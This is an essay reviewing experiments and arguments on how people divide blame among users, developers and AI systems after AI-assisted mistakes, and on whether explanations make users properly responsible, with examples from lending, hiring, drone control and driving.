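Participants' comments show that they disagreed about whether to blame machines at all. Of the 993 people whose comments the researchers could classify, 417 stressed the AI's role or said outright that it was to blame. Another 174 rejected the idea, with comments such as "blame cannot be assigned to software". Others pointed to the people who had programmed or used it. The vignette a participant had read accounted for only about 3% of the variation in blame on the AI, but the vignette and these views together accounted for about 44%. Someone who thinks software can't deserve blame won't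 blame it more when its reason is offensive.

People who blamed the AI more did not blame the user much less. Participants who stressed the AI's role blamed it almost 1.8 points more than others did, but the two groups differed by only 0.04 points in how much they blamed the user, and those who stressed the AI's role blamed the developer slightly more. The mushroom participants showed no trade-off either, although they, unlike outsiders, had a motive to shift blame.

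### Explaining a mistake afterwards

*Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) studied how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect whom people blame. According to Lima and colleagues, it found that people blamed users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake. Lima and colleagues found no such reduction in their own studies.

The two results may concern different kinds of explanation. Systemy's email gives a reason for a decision without admitting an error. A machine can explain a mistake only after making it, so the user can't be at fault for failing to act on the explanation. The explanation may even clear her of blame. Suppose a warehouse robot brings the wrong box and then reports that two shelves carry the same label. A supervisor who suspected the worker of entering the wrong order now knows that she didn't. In the Path Model, this affects the judgement of who caused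 the event, which comes before the judgement of whether she could have prevented it.

If that is right, the same fact could help or hurt the user depending on when she learns it. A warning about duplicate labels before the robot sets off gives her a chance to check the box, but if she ignores it, her supervisor has more reason to blame her.

### Explanations that suggest a mind

The wording of an explanation can also affect how people see the AI. "The model gave this feature a large weight" and "the model thinks this feature is important" might describe the same calculation, but the second suggests that the system has a mind. In *Mindful Explanations*, Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023) first searched 3,533 research articles on explainable AI for such language. They found three main types: metaphors such as "to learn", words suggesting awareness such as "to consider", and words suggesting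 agency such as "to make decisions".

Next, 199 people read a vignette in which an AI system causes harm. Some also read an explanation that attributed a mind to the system, some read one that didn't, and some read none. The first group was more likely to rate the AI as aware of the harm it caused.

To test whether people would shift responsibility back to humans, the researchers told participants that the experts behind the system had known about the possible harm. Participants rated the experts' responsibility and then rated the AI's again. Ratings of the AI's responsibility fell among participants given a neutral explanation or none, but those given an explanation that attributed a mind to the AI continued to hold it responsible.

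This is some evidence that an explanation can make the AI look like the real decision-maker, but the effect comes from the wording rather than from giving a reason, since a neutral explanation didn't do this. The ratings also concern the AI and the experts who created it, so they don't show whether people would blame a user less.

The hiring study has a similar complication. The email without an explanation says "we are not able to offer you a position" and never mentions the AI, while both emails with explanations add that the AI system "has decided this". The groups therefore differed both in whether they read a reason and in how prominently the AI appeared as the decision-maker. This wording might raise blame on the AI and lower blame on Systemy, although participants in all groups had already read that the AI makes the hiring decisions. Blame on the AI didn't rise, but the wording could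 have offset part of a drop.

### How much did the user contribute?

Outsiders could be wrong about how much a user contributed, and to show this we need a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* expresses a person's causal responsibility as a share of the outcome, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

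human share = uncertainty left after learning the AI's output / total uncertainty

Both uncertainties are about the final result. The person's share is zero if the result can be fully predicted from the AI's output, because she adds nothing, and 100% if the output doesn't help predict the result at all.

Suppose a user of a mushroom app gives the final answer, and half of her answers are "edible" and half "poisonous". The total uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If she agrees with the app nine times out of ten, whichever answer it gives, the uncertainty left after learning the app's answer is

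−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is therefore about 47%. If she agrees 99 times out of 100, it falls to about 8%.

A large share doesn't mean a useful contribution. Someone who overrules the app one time in ten has a share of 47% even if she is wrong every time. A user who accepts every recommendation has a share of zero, but that doesn't excuse her from blame, because she could have refused any of them.

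Under this measure, an explanation changes a user's computed contribution only if it changes what she does. Someone reviewing a wrong decision might consider her more responsible even if she would have accepted the same recommendation without the explanation, because the explanation showed her a reason to doubt it.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* compared the computed share of responsibility with participants' own ratings in two laboratory experiments. Participants classified items with help from systems of differing ability. In their study of pairs, Douer and Meyer also asked observers to assess the user's responsibility.

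Observers may overrate the user's contribution if they give too little weight to how good the AI is. For example, a supervisor might see an employee approve 100 recommendations, one of which is wrong. If the AI is usually right and the employee has no better information, following it is sensible, and almost all of the results come from the AI. But each approval looks like her own decision, so the supervisor may blame her for the one mistake without considering the other 99 approvals. An explanation might strengthen the impression that she made each decision herself, because it suggests that she weighed reasons each time.

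If participants overrated the user's contribution equally in all of Lima and colleagues' groups, every group's ratings would rise, but the differences between groups would stay the same. The same applies to any general tendency to judge others more harshly than oneself, so an experiment can measure the effect of an explanation correctly even when the overall level of blame is inaccurate.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, on accidents in which a car injures a pedestrian. The person in the car was the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi, and none of them could control the vehicle. Participants still assigned more responsibility to the people in the driverless cars than to the ordinary taxi passenger, whether they judged from a first-person or a third-person perspective. The people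 in the driverless cars could not have prevented the accident by noticing an error, so participants evidently also had other grounds for holding someone responsible for using an automated system.

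## Drone oversight and bank lending: responsibility when nothing is explained

How responsible someone feels for acting on an AI's recommendation could depend on many things besides an explanation, such as whether they had a real choice and whether they were working with a machine or a person. Several experiments vary these conditions without explaining the AI's output to anyone. Their results provide a comparison for the small effects of explanations in the mushroom experiments, and suggest reasons people might blame themselves other than having missed a visible error.

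### The drone that always crashed

In the drone experiment, 274 people each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying by itself. Beside the video they saw readings such as the battery level, the wind speed and the distance to the next obstacle. Towards the end of each video, a sound announced an emergency and the interface highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later the video disappeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Faas and colleagues let one group choose from all six. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

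*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in more detail. In the first nine videos, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI always left that action available. After each choice, participants learned whether the drone had survived and, if not, why it had crashed. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

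Those with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. To compare the groups, the researchers used a statistic called *H*, which is based on ranks. It puts all the ratings in order and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are. With four groups, *H* should be around 3 if the number of actions makes no difference. For responsibility, it was 98.87. Dividing *H* by one less than the number of participants gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups:

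98.87 / 273 ≈ 0.36

| Rating | *H* | Share of variation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Own causal involvement | 58.58 | 21% |
| Own knowledge | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

By comparison, explanations had an average effect on self-blame of about *d* = 0.14 in the two mushroom experiments, which accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation. The tasks and questions differ too much to compare exactly, but taking away someone's choice evidently matters far more than showing them a heat map.

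The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI and its developer did not change between groups, but in the results, only ratings of the developer showed no significant difference. Ratings of the AI differed significantly (*p* < .01), specifically between the groups with one and six actions. The researchers write that these ratings "varied more" with one action, which leaves the direction unclear. So the experiment can't establish whether people with one action shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI.

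### Being able to act and being able to notice

Everyone watched the same videos, heard the same alarm and saw the same highlighted readings, so the groups had the same chance to notice that the drone was in trouble. They differed in their power to do something about it. In the Path Model, that power is the physical part of capacity, whereas an explanation mainly affects the cognitive part.

The two parts may not be separate in people's minds. Participants who had only one action available also gave lower ratings for knowledge, which covered whether they could have foreseen the crash and whether they understood why it happened. With a single button, they may have had little reason to work out which action was right, and they did decide faster than the others. Or they may have felt that they had no say and answered the other questions accordingly. In either case, people's belief that they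 could have foreseen harm can change even when they have the same information.

The choice in the last video was also an illusion, since no action could have saved the drone. Participants with several actions probably didn't know this. In each earlier video one action had worked, so when their choice failed they could easily conclude that they had picked the wrong one. Participants who had only one action had no alternative to regret. Those with several actions had also made more mistakes in the first nine videos, so they had more practice at seeing a crash as their own doing.

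This complicates one inference by Faas and colleagues, that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They base it on finding no significant difference in felt responsibility between the groups with two, four and six actions. They also warn designers against "pseudo-choices", options that make no real difference. But all the choices in the video participants judged were of this kind, and people with several of them still felt responsible, so the appearance of choice seems to have been enough. The experiment could also have missed moderate differences between these three groups, because with about 68 people in each it had 80% power only for a *d* of about 0.48 or larger, even before the correction for multiple comparisons.

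Participants could also reject every action, and those offered only one did so in about 3% of their decisions. Rejecting the AI's recommendation did not help a drone in trouble, whereas a user in the mushroom experiments would have prevented the poisoning by rejecting the recommendation. An explanation that exposes an error is useful to her because she can leave the mushroom where it is. If she could only press "accept", noticing the error would give her much less reason to blame herself.

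Two other studies support the idea that a person's role matters. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, about 40 people rated how responsible they felt for the outcome of their orders. The ratings averaged 81% when they commanded a human and 82% when they commanded a robot, but only 56% when they were an intermediary.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, asked 300 people to judge a fictional reviewer after a legal recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first version, the AI only searched and organised documents. In the second, it also produced a recommendation and a rationale, which the reviewer could check and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for procedural errors before confirming the result.

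| Rating (1 to 7) | AI organises documents | AI recommends | AI does most of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

Observers held the reviewer less responsible when she had less control, but the versions also differed in what the AI did, so control may not be the cause. Asking observers about her control doesn't help much, because the story had just told them how much she could inspect or change. The second version is the closest to an explained recommendation, and observers held the reviewer less responsible there than in the first. But that version introduced the recommendation and the rationale together, so Liu and Li can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of giving advice.

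In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than a taxi passenger who had equally little control. So control alone can't explain how much responsibility people assign, and something about using an AI seems to increase it.

### A mistake at the bank

Nyilasy and colleagues propose one such source of responsibility. They ran four experiments with 1,801 people in total, all about a bank's lending department. Participants read that they, or an employee, assessed loan applications in a team with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit later found that the team had made a mistake. The stories gave no indication of which member had caused it, no explanation of the AI's output, and no sign of an error that anyone could have noticed.

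Participants then divided responsibility between the two team members on sliders from 0 to 100. A score of 50 is an even split, and higher scores mean more responsibility for the person named in the second column.

| Experiment | Person judged | Mistake | Partner is an AI | Partner is human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Employee 1 | Falsified client information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
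| 2 | Employee 1 | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Oneself | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | "Jo" | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

(For the falsified information, the paper also gives the first average as 65.6, but 64.6 fits its other figures.)

On average, the person with an AI partner received about 10 points more. The result held for both serious and minor mistakes, and when participants judged themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues call the effect AI-induced human responsibility. They find it striking because people usually prefer to shift blame away from themselves, and an AI would seem an easy target. When participants judged themselves, the average *d* was about 0.4, nearly three times the estimated effect of explanations on self-blame in the mushroom experiments.

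But the slider may exaggerate how much responsibility people took on. A participant who thinks software can't be responsible for anything has to push the slider all the way towards herself when her partner is an AI, but can leave it in the middle when her partner is a colleague. If she rated each party on a separate scale, she might give herself the same rating both times. Comments in the hiring and hospital studies showed that many people do think this way about software. The answers in the first lending experiment were also much more spread out with an AI partner (a standard deviation of 33 against 24), as we would expect if some participants moved the slider to one end. The experiments are good evidence that people assign more of the responsibility to a human partner than to an AI, but weaker evidence that they feel guiltier after working with an AI.

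### Why the human gets more

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seems to make their own decisions. People see an AI as working within instructions and limits set by others. The human is the one who could have questioned or overruled it, so the responsibility falls to her.

In the second experiment, participants used similar sliders to rate which team member had more freedom, independence and choice. Employee 1 scored about 71 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. The researchers then estimated how much of the effect on responsibility goes through these ratings:

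total effect (12.15 points) = through autonomy (5.33) + remainder (6.82)

Autonomy therefore accounts for less than half of the effect, even if the autonomy ratings reflect what caused it. They may not, because participants rated responsibility first, and someone who had just assigned most of it to Employee 1 might have justified that answer by describing Employee 1 as the freer of the two. The researchers measured autonomy only in this experiment, in which everyone judged another person, so they haven't tested whether it explains why people hold themselves responsible.

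They did test some alternative explanations. In the third experiment, they examined whether an AI colleague threatens people's sense of worth, which might make them own up to mistakes in order to feel valuable. Participants with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened than the others, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. In the first experiment, neither participants' confidence in their team nor their tendency to present themselves favourably explained the effect.

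The fourth experiment examined whether people give an AI less responsibility because it seems to have less of a mind. Participants rated the AI as having less of a mind than a human colleague, by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but these ratings did not significantly predict how they divided responsibility. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports, by contrast, that people blame an AI more when they see more of a mind in it. Perhaps people consider an AI's mind when they judge it alone, but its role when they judge it as part of a team. The tests of alternative explanations could also have missed modest links, and the researchers did not preregister their analyses.

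If the autonomy account is right, people can blame themselves for an AI's mistake without thinking they could have noticed it. A loan officer might reason that the system only did what it was set up to do, and that somebody had to answer for the decision. This would help explain the second mushroom experiment, in which participants blamed themselves although they tended to doubt they could have noticed the error.

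Because both groups used the same app, its perceived autonomy could explain a difference between people who saw explanations and people who didn't only if the explanations changed how autonomous it seemed. A heat map might leave the user with more responsibility by making the app look like a machine following a fixed procedure, while a written argument might leave her with less by making it look like an adviser with its own judgement. Nyilasy and colleagues list explainability among the features that future studies should vary.

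### When a machine's advice lowers self-blame

Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, found the opposite pattern. Participants imagined going to a shop for a particular smartphone, buying a different model suggested by either a clerk or an "algorithm-based website", and later finding it disappointing. They rated their responsibility for the choice from 1 to 10, and did so again after a second scenario set a year later.

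| Scenario | Clerk's suggestion | Website's suggestion | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.4 | 6.6 | .09 |
| A year later | 8.1 | 6.4 | .04 |

In this experiment, people felt less responsible after following a machine. The researchers had predicted this, partly because people may expect a machine's suggestions to be more accurate, which would make following them more reasonable. They had also predicted differences in regret, guilt and disappointment, but found none. If people really blamed themselves less after following the website, we might expect them to feel less guilty too.

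The evidence is thin. The researchers kept only 38 of the 85 participants. They excluded 26 for giving inconsistent answers about whether they were sorry or satisfied, and 13 for taking too long. The differences are fairly large, with a *d* of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, but the margin of error is about as large. A *p* of .04 is also weak support when the study made at least eight comparisons (four feelings in two scenarios).

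Still, the bank and the phone shop differ enough that both results could be right. The loan officer and the AI share a duty towards clients, and their mistake harms other people, whereas the shopper has no such duty and only she is worse off. She also gave up a phone she had already chosen. If a clerk talked her out of it, she may blame herself for trusting a salesperson who might have wanted to sell the other model, a possibility Beretta and colleagues mention. A website may seem more neutral, so she may blame herself less for following it. On this reading, the clerk raised her sense of responsibility and the website did not lower it.

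The ratings also work differently, since the shopper rated only herself, while the loan officer had to divide a fixed total. As in the first lending experiment, answers varied more when the partner was a machine, with standard deviations of 3.2 for the website and 1.6 for the clerk in the first scenario. People seem to agree less about how responsible they are when they follow a machine than when they follow a person.

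Other comparisons of human and machine partners show little difference. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a version of the dictator game, in which a player decides how to split money with someone who has no say. Participants made this decision jointly with either another person or a machine. The type of partner had no significant effect on how responsible or guilty they felt.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, people tended to hold a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI, whether the decision-maker had followed selfish advice (37.8 against 35.7) or generous advice (37.5 against 35.0). This agrees with the bank experiments, though the gap is only about 2 points. The adviser's score depended much more on whether the decision-maker followed the advice, and was only 15.9 when she defied a human adviser.

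### Compared with working alone

None of these comparisons shows how responsible people would feel without a partner. The closest evidence comes from Longin and colleagues' story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. After a crash, observers held her 28 points less responsible on the 200-point scale if her AI assistant was active than if it was switched off.

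This is consistent with the bank experiments. A driver may lose some responsibility to an AI assistant, but less than she would to a human passenger who gave the same warning. So whether an AI seems to reduce or increase people's responsibility depends partly on whether the comparison is with working alone or with another person. The mushroom experiments compared an AI that gave explanations with the same AI without them, so neither result applies to them directly.

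Longin and colleagues also found that observers still held the driver more responsible for a crash than the active assistant, by 68 points. If the driver avoided the crash, observers rated the two about equally, because they gave the assistant far more credit for success than blame for failure. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the steering wheel.

In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers described the assistant as an ordinary device without AI. Observers no longer assigned it more responsibility for a crash when it was active, and the researchers conclude that people share responsibility only with AI. The assistant's ratings support this convincingly, since being active raised its rating by 47 points when it was an AI but lowered it by 14 when it was an ordinary device. The evidence is weaker for the driver, whose responsibility also fell with the ordinary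 device, by 17 points. The researchers' main test did not find this drop significant, but their 95% confidence interval for it, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. The drop with the AI was only about 10 points larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the drop in the driver's responsibility may therefore have come from having a warning system at all, whether or not it used AI.

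## The argument that explanations make users properly responsible

The ratings in these experiments show how responsible people think someone is, and people can be wrong about that. A driver may blame herself for a danger nobody could have seen, and an observer may excuse a reviewer who ignored an obvious fault. The ratings therefore don't settle when a user ought to blame herself. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that an explanation is often what makes the person who acts on an AI's recommendation properly responsible for the decision, meaning that it is fair to blame her if she does wrong and to praise her if she does right. If they are correct, a user who blames herself more because she saw an explanation may be judging herself accurately.

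### From a responsibility gap to an explanation

Baum and colleagues' main example is Herbert, a human resources manager whose company uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The system ranks one applicant, April, last because she is a Black woman. If it also rejects her automatically, there may be nobody she can fairly blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The argument starts from the claim that such gaps are bad when the stakes are high. A manager who knows that others can fairly blame him has a reason to decide carefully. Justice also matters, because April's rejection, unlike a natural disaster, came from a system that people built and chose to use, and she can reasonably want one of them to admit the wrong and apologise. Baum and colleagues accept some gaps, such as those in film recommendations, where little is at stake, or in self-driving cars that have no time to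 hand control to a person.

Their next premise is that closing a gap often requires a human to make the final decision. The alternative is to blame the developers, or whoever bought the system, for an earlier choice that led to the harm. But so many people contribute to a system that it may be unclear who was at fault, or whether anyone was. Even careful developers may not foresee a particular biased output, since good overall statistics can hide the bias. And if the system is the best that anyone could build, they did nothing wrong by building it, even though it occasionally produces a bad decision. If Herbert makes the decision himself, there is at least one clear candidate for blame.

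To be responsible, the person who makes a decision must also meet an epistemic condition. In Baum and colleagues' version, a person is directly responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know it "under relevant descriptions". Suppose a woman flips a light switch and, through a fault she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. She knows that she is turning on the light but not that she is electrocuting anyone, so she is not responsible for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April when he follows the recommendation. But if a trustworthy body has accredited the system and he can't see what its ranking was based on, he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her.

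An explanation can put him in that position. If it lists April's race and gender among the factors, he can see the discrimination. If it lists her postcode, hobbies and university, he can suspect that these stand in for her race and check how the system ranked applicants with otherwise similar profiles.

The need for an explanation is greater when Herbert and the system disagree. Suppose he has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, for good but not conclusive reasons, but the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary either way, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for it. He and the system may usually agree, but Baum and colleagues argue that a recommendation is pointless when they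 do, since it can improve his decisions only by changing his mind.

They want explanations to give the system's reasons, including what information it relied on, whether each item counted for or against the applicant, and how strongly. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and the explanation is that the system would have recommended her if not for the bribe. Herbert still can't tell whether the bribe counted against April's character or only cancelled the value of her degree. He might agree with only one of these reasons.

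The argument is most open to doubt where it moves from the epistemic condition to explanations. Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could sometimes settle a disagreement by comparing his own track record with the system's. He could also interview April or call her referees. An explanation is therefore one way for him to find out what he is doing, and Baum and colleagues claim only that it is often the most suitable.

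The condition also requires only that Herbert be in a position to know about the discrimination, even if he doesn't notice it. The ratings in the second mushroom experiment measure only whether participants believed they could have recognised the app's mistake, so they don't establish whether participants met this condition.

### A loan officer and three versions of the same mistake

Suppose a loan officer reviews an application for $10,000 from a 26-year-old tenant. Her screen shows his age, address, job and income. The bank's AI system also searches credit records, which she can't see. It mistakenly uses the records of a retired homeowner who has the same name and no debts, and it recommends approval. But the tenant already pays $600 a month on other loans. The officer approves the application, the tenant can't keep up with the repayments, and he loses his car.

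If the screen showed only "approve", the officer had no sign of the mistake. She knew she was granting a loan, but she could not have known the borrower could not afford it. As long as she had good grounds to trust the system and the bank had not told her to check for debts herself, she has reason to regret what happened but not to blame herself for missing the error.

Now suppose the screen showed "approve, because he has a steady job and has lived at the same address for four years". Both facts match the application and sound like good reasons. But the explanation is false, because the recommendation depended on the other man's credit record. The officer could have checked every word and found nothing wrong, so she was no better placed to notice the mistake than she would have been with no explanation. She would be just as wrong to blame herself, even if she later feels she should have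 wondered why the explanation left out debts.

Such an explanation may be particularly persuasive if it matches what the officer already cares about. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that tailoring explanations to a user's criteria can steer her decisions, especially when the explanations are plausible but inaccurate.

Finally, suppose the screen showed "approve, because he is retired, owns his home and has no debts". This explanation visibly contradicts the application beside it, which describes a 26-year-old tenant. Unlike the beginners in the building-style experiment, the officer could notice this without special knowledge, by comparing two lines on a screen. If she had time to read them and the authority to stop the loan, she should blame herself for being careless, but not for everything that went wrong, because she did not confuse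 the two men. If the bank allowed her ten seconds per application, it also deserves much of the blame for her carelessness.

The incoherent explanation is the accurate one. It gives the real basis for the recommendation, so it could have exposed the mistake. The officer therefore has more to blame herself for when the explanation is accurate than when it is misleading.

### Can developers use explanations to move the blame?

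Before their hiring and hospital studies, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argued in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that post-hoc explanations can make it harder to hold the right people responsible. They worry mainly about people subject to a decision, such as a loan applicant. An explanation can make him feel that he understands and controls the decision when he doesn't. If a bank refuses him for lack of collateral, he learns the reason but may have no way to get collateral. Others may still think he could have changed the result, and hold him partly responsible for it.

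Developers can take advantage of this because they choose what the explanations contain. They can make a scapegoat of the AI by presenting it as the one who weighed the reasons, or of the applicant by presenting them as someone the developers informed and empowered. Lima and colleagues write less about users, but they note that users, being close to the harmful decision, may absorb the developers' responsibility. The loan officer who saw the convincing explanation is in this position. The developer could point out that she read the reasons and approved the loan anyway, even though those reasons could not have helped her catch the mistake.

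The evidence for such a shift is limited. Lima and colleagues expected people to blame an AI more if it gave reasons, since blame is partly a response to the reasons behind an act. In their later hiring study, a plain explanation neither raised blame on the AI nor lowered blame on the developer. But participants judged a vignette, so their ratings don't show how a company would use an explanation to defend itself after real harm.

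Defenders of explanations have a good reply, and Baum and colleagues already make much of it. They require an explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation. An officer who receives a false explanation does not meet the epistemic condition, so she is not properly responsible for the mistake, whatever the developer claims. Baum and colleagues also don't excuse developers who could and should have done more to prevent the harm, and a user who sees the system's real reasons is well placed to discover that the developers failed to do so.

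Defenders could add that withholding explanations would not protect the officer. She would still be the person who approved the loan, and people tend to blame the human who had the final say. She would also lose a chance to catch the error.

This reply is convincing as an account of who deserves blame, but the officer usually can't check whether an explanation is accurate, and many explanations are only approximations. Baum and colleagues give the example of LIME, a method that explains an output by building a simpler model that behaves like the original for similar cases. LIME can reveal a real fault, such as an image classifier that identifies an animal as a wolf because there is snow in the picture. But the simpler model can also give the same answers as the original for different reasons.

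The reply can also reopen the responsibility gap by leaving nobody to blame. The false explanation excuses the officer, and the developers may have been unable to foresee that the system would confuse the two men.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a possible way to deal with such cases. They argue that people who set the terms on which an AI agent acts must answer for the results even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier. Their argument concerns systems that take many actions without asking for approval, but it also suits the bank, which could have tested how its system matches names before using it. Lima and colleagues also want to settle responsibilities early, with laws that set out what developers and users must each answer for. They prefer systems whose workings people can follow directly.

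### Choosing not to see the explanation

The loan officer saw whatever explanation the system provided, but some systems let users decide whether to see one. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested what people choose when an explanation might reveal discrimination. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 online participants acted as loan officers and reviewed pairs of requests from unemployed borrowers for real $10,000 loans. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both.

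The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% of those offered an explanation chose to see it. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. The second group was more likely to look at the ratings and less likely to look at the explanations. The difference for explanations was about 10 percentage points in a condition that drew attention to checking for unfairness. Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Preference for explainable AI*, puts it at 8.8 points.

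Chan tested whether these participants skipped explanations simply because they thought explanations would not help them earn the bonus. The test replaced the borrowers' race and gender with irrelevant details. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), used odd and even phone numbers. The difference between the two bonus groups then almost disappeared. If people with a repayment bonus had thought all explanations were a waste of time, they should have skipped these too. Chan concludes that the pattern is consistent with wilful ignorance.

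According to Altiorem, participants were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally when they learned from the explanation that race and gender had raised the predicted risk. These figures imply a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most participants still did not move towards equal treatment.

A second experiment suggests a more innocent reason for declining an explanation, which is that people may not see how useful it would be. Participants considered a loan that the AI had rated as high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. They stated how much they would pay to find out whether this was the reason, then learned that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the employment gap would now be a poor guide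 to the risk. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, whereas it rose by 23.7% when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

The epistemic condition suggests that declining an explanation doesn't excuse someone who then follows a bad recommendation, at least if the explanation would have exposed the mistake. If the loan officer could have read "retired homeowner" with one click, she was in a position to know that something was wrong. She is in much the same situation as a colleague who had the words on the screen and ignored them. If the click would have brought up the convincing but false explanation, looking would not have helped. She may have been careless not to look, but that is not why the applicant lost his car.

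Her reason for declining also matters. An officer who didn't realise that the explanation could help her made a mistake in reasoning, which is easy to forgive if nobody had trained her. An officer who suspected discrimination and preferred not to have it confirmed did something worse. Declining added to her fault, because she kept herself ignorant to protect her bonus. She can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't discriminate knowingly, because then anyone could get the same excuse by looking away, and the applicant would suffer the same discrimination.

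Chan also examined how people judge someone who chooses not to learn what influenced an AI's rating. The plan was for participants to pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of another person who had made a selfish decision. In different scenarios, that person knew that the AI took race into account, did not know, or had chosen not to find out. Altiorem reports that penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the rating. It is unclear whether the comparison is with people who knew or with people who could not have known. In either case, participants did not treat avoiding the information as a full excuse. Because they were punishing others, the result doesn't show whether people who avoid such information blame themselves.

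### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In Harvard Business Review, Chan argues that explainability cannot be left entirely to individual choice when people have an incentive not to look. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it, among other things. Most systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk.

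The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments have moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Explanations may be necessary for people to catch an AI's mistakes, but they don't ensure that people will. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that this depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer can identify them and do anything effective about them. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The participants in the drone study were in this position when every available action led to a crash.

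The loan officer who saw the convincing explanation had the authority to refuse the loan, and she may have known all about over-reliance. She still could not have interpreted the output correctly, because the explanation misrepresented what the output was based on. Naming her as the overseer would not make her properly responsible for that mistake. If the explanation had been accurate but hidden behind a button, she could have caught the mistake by pressing the button. But if the bank paid her a bonus that discouraged her from looking, it would share the blame when she didn't.
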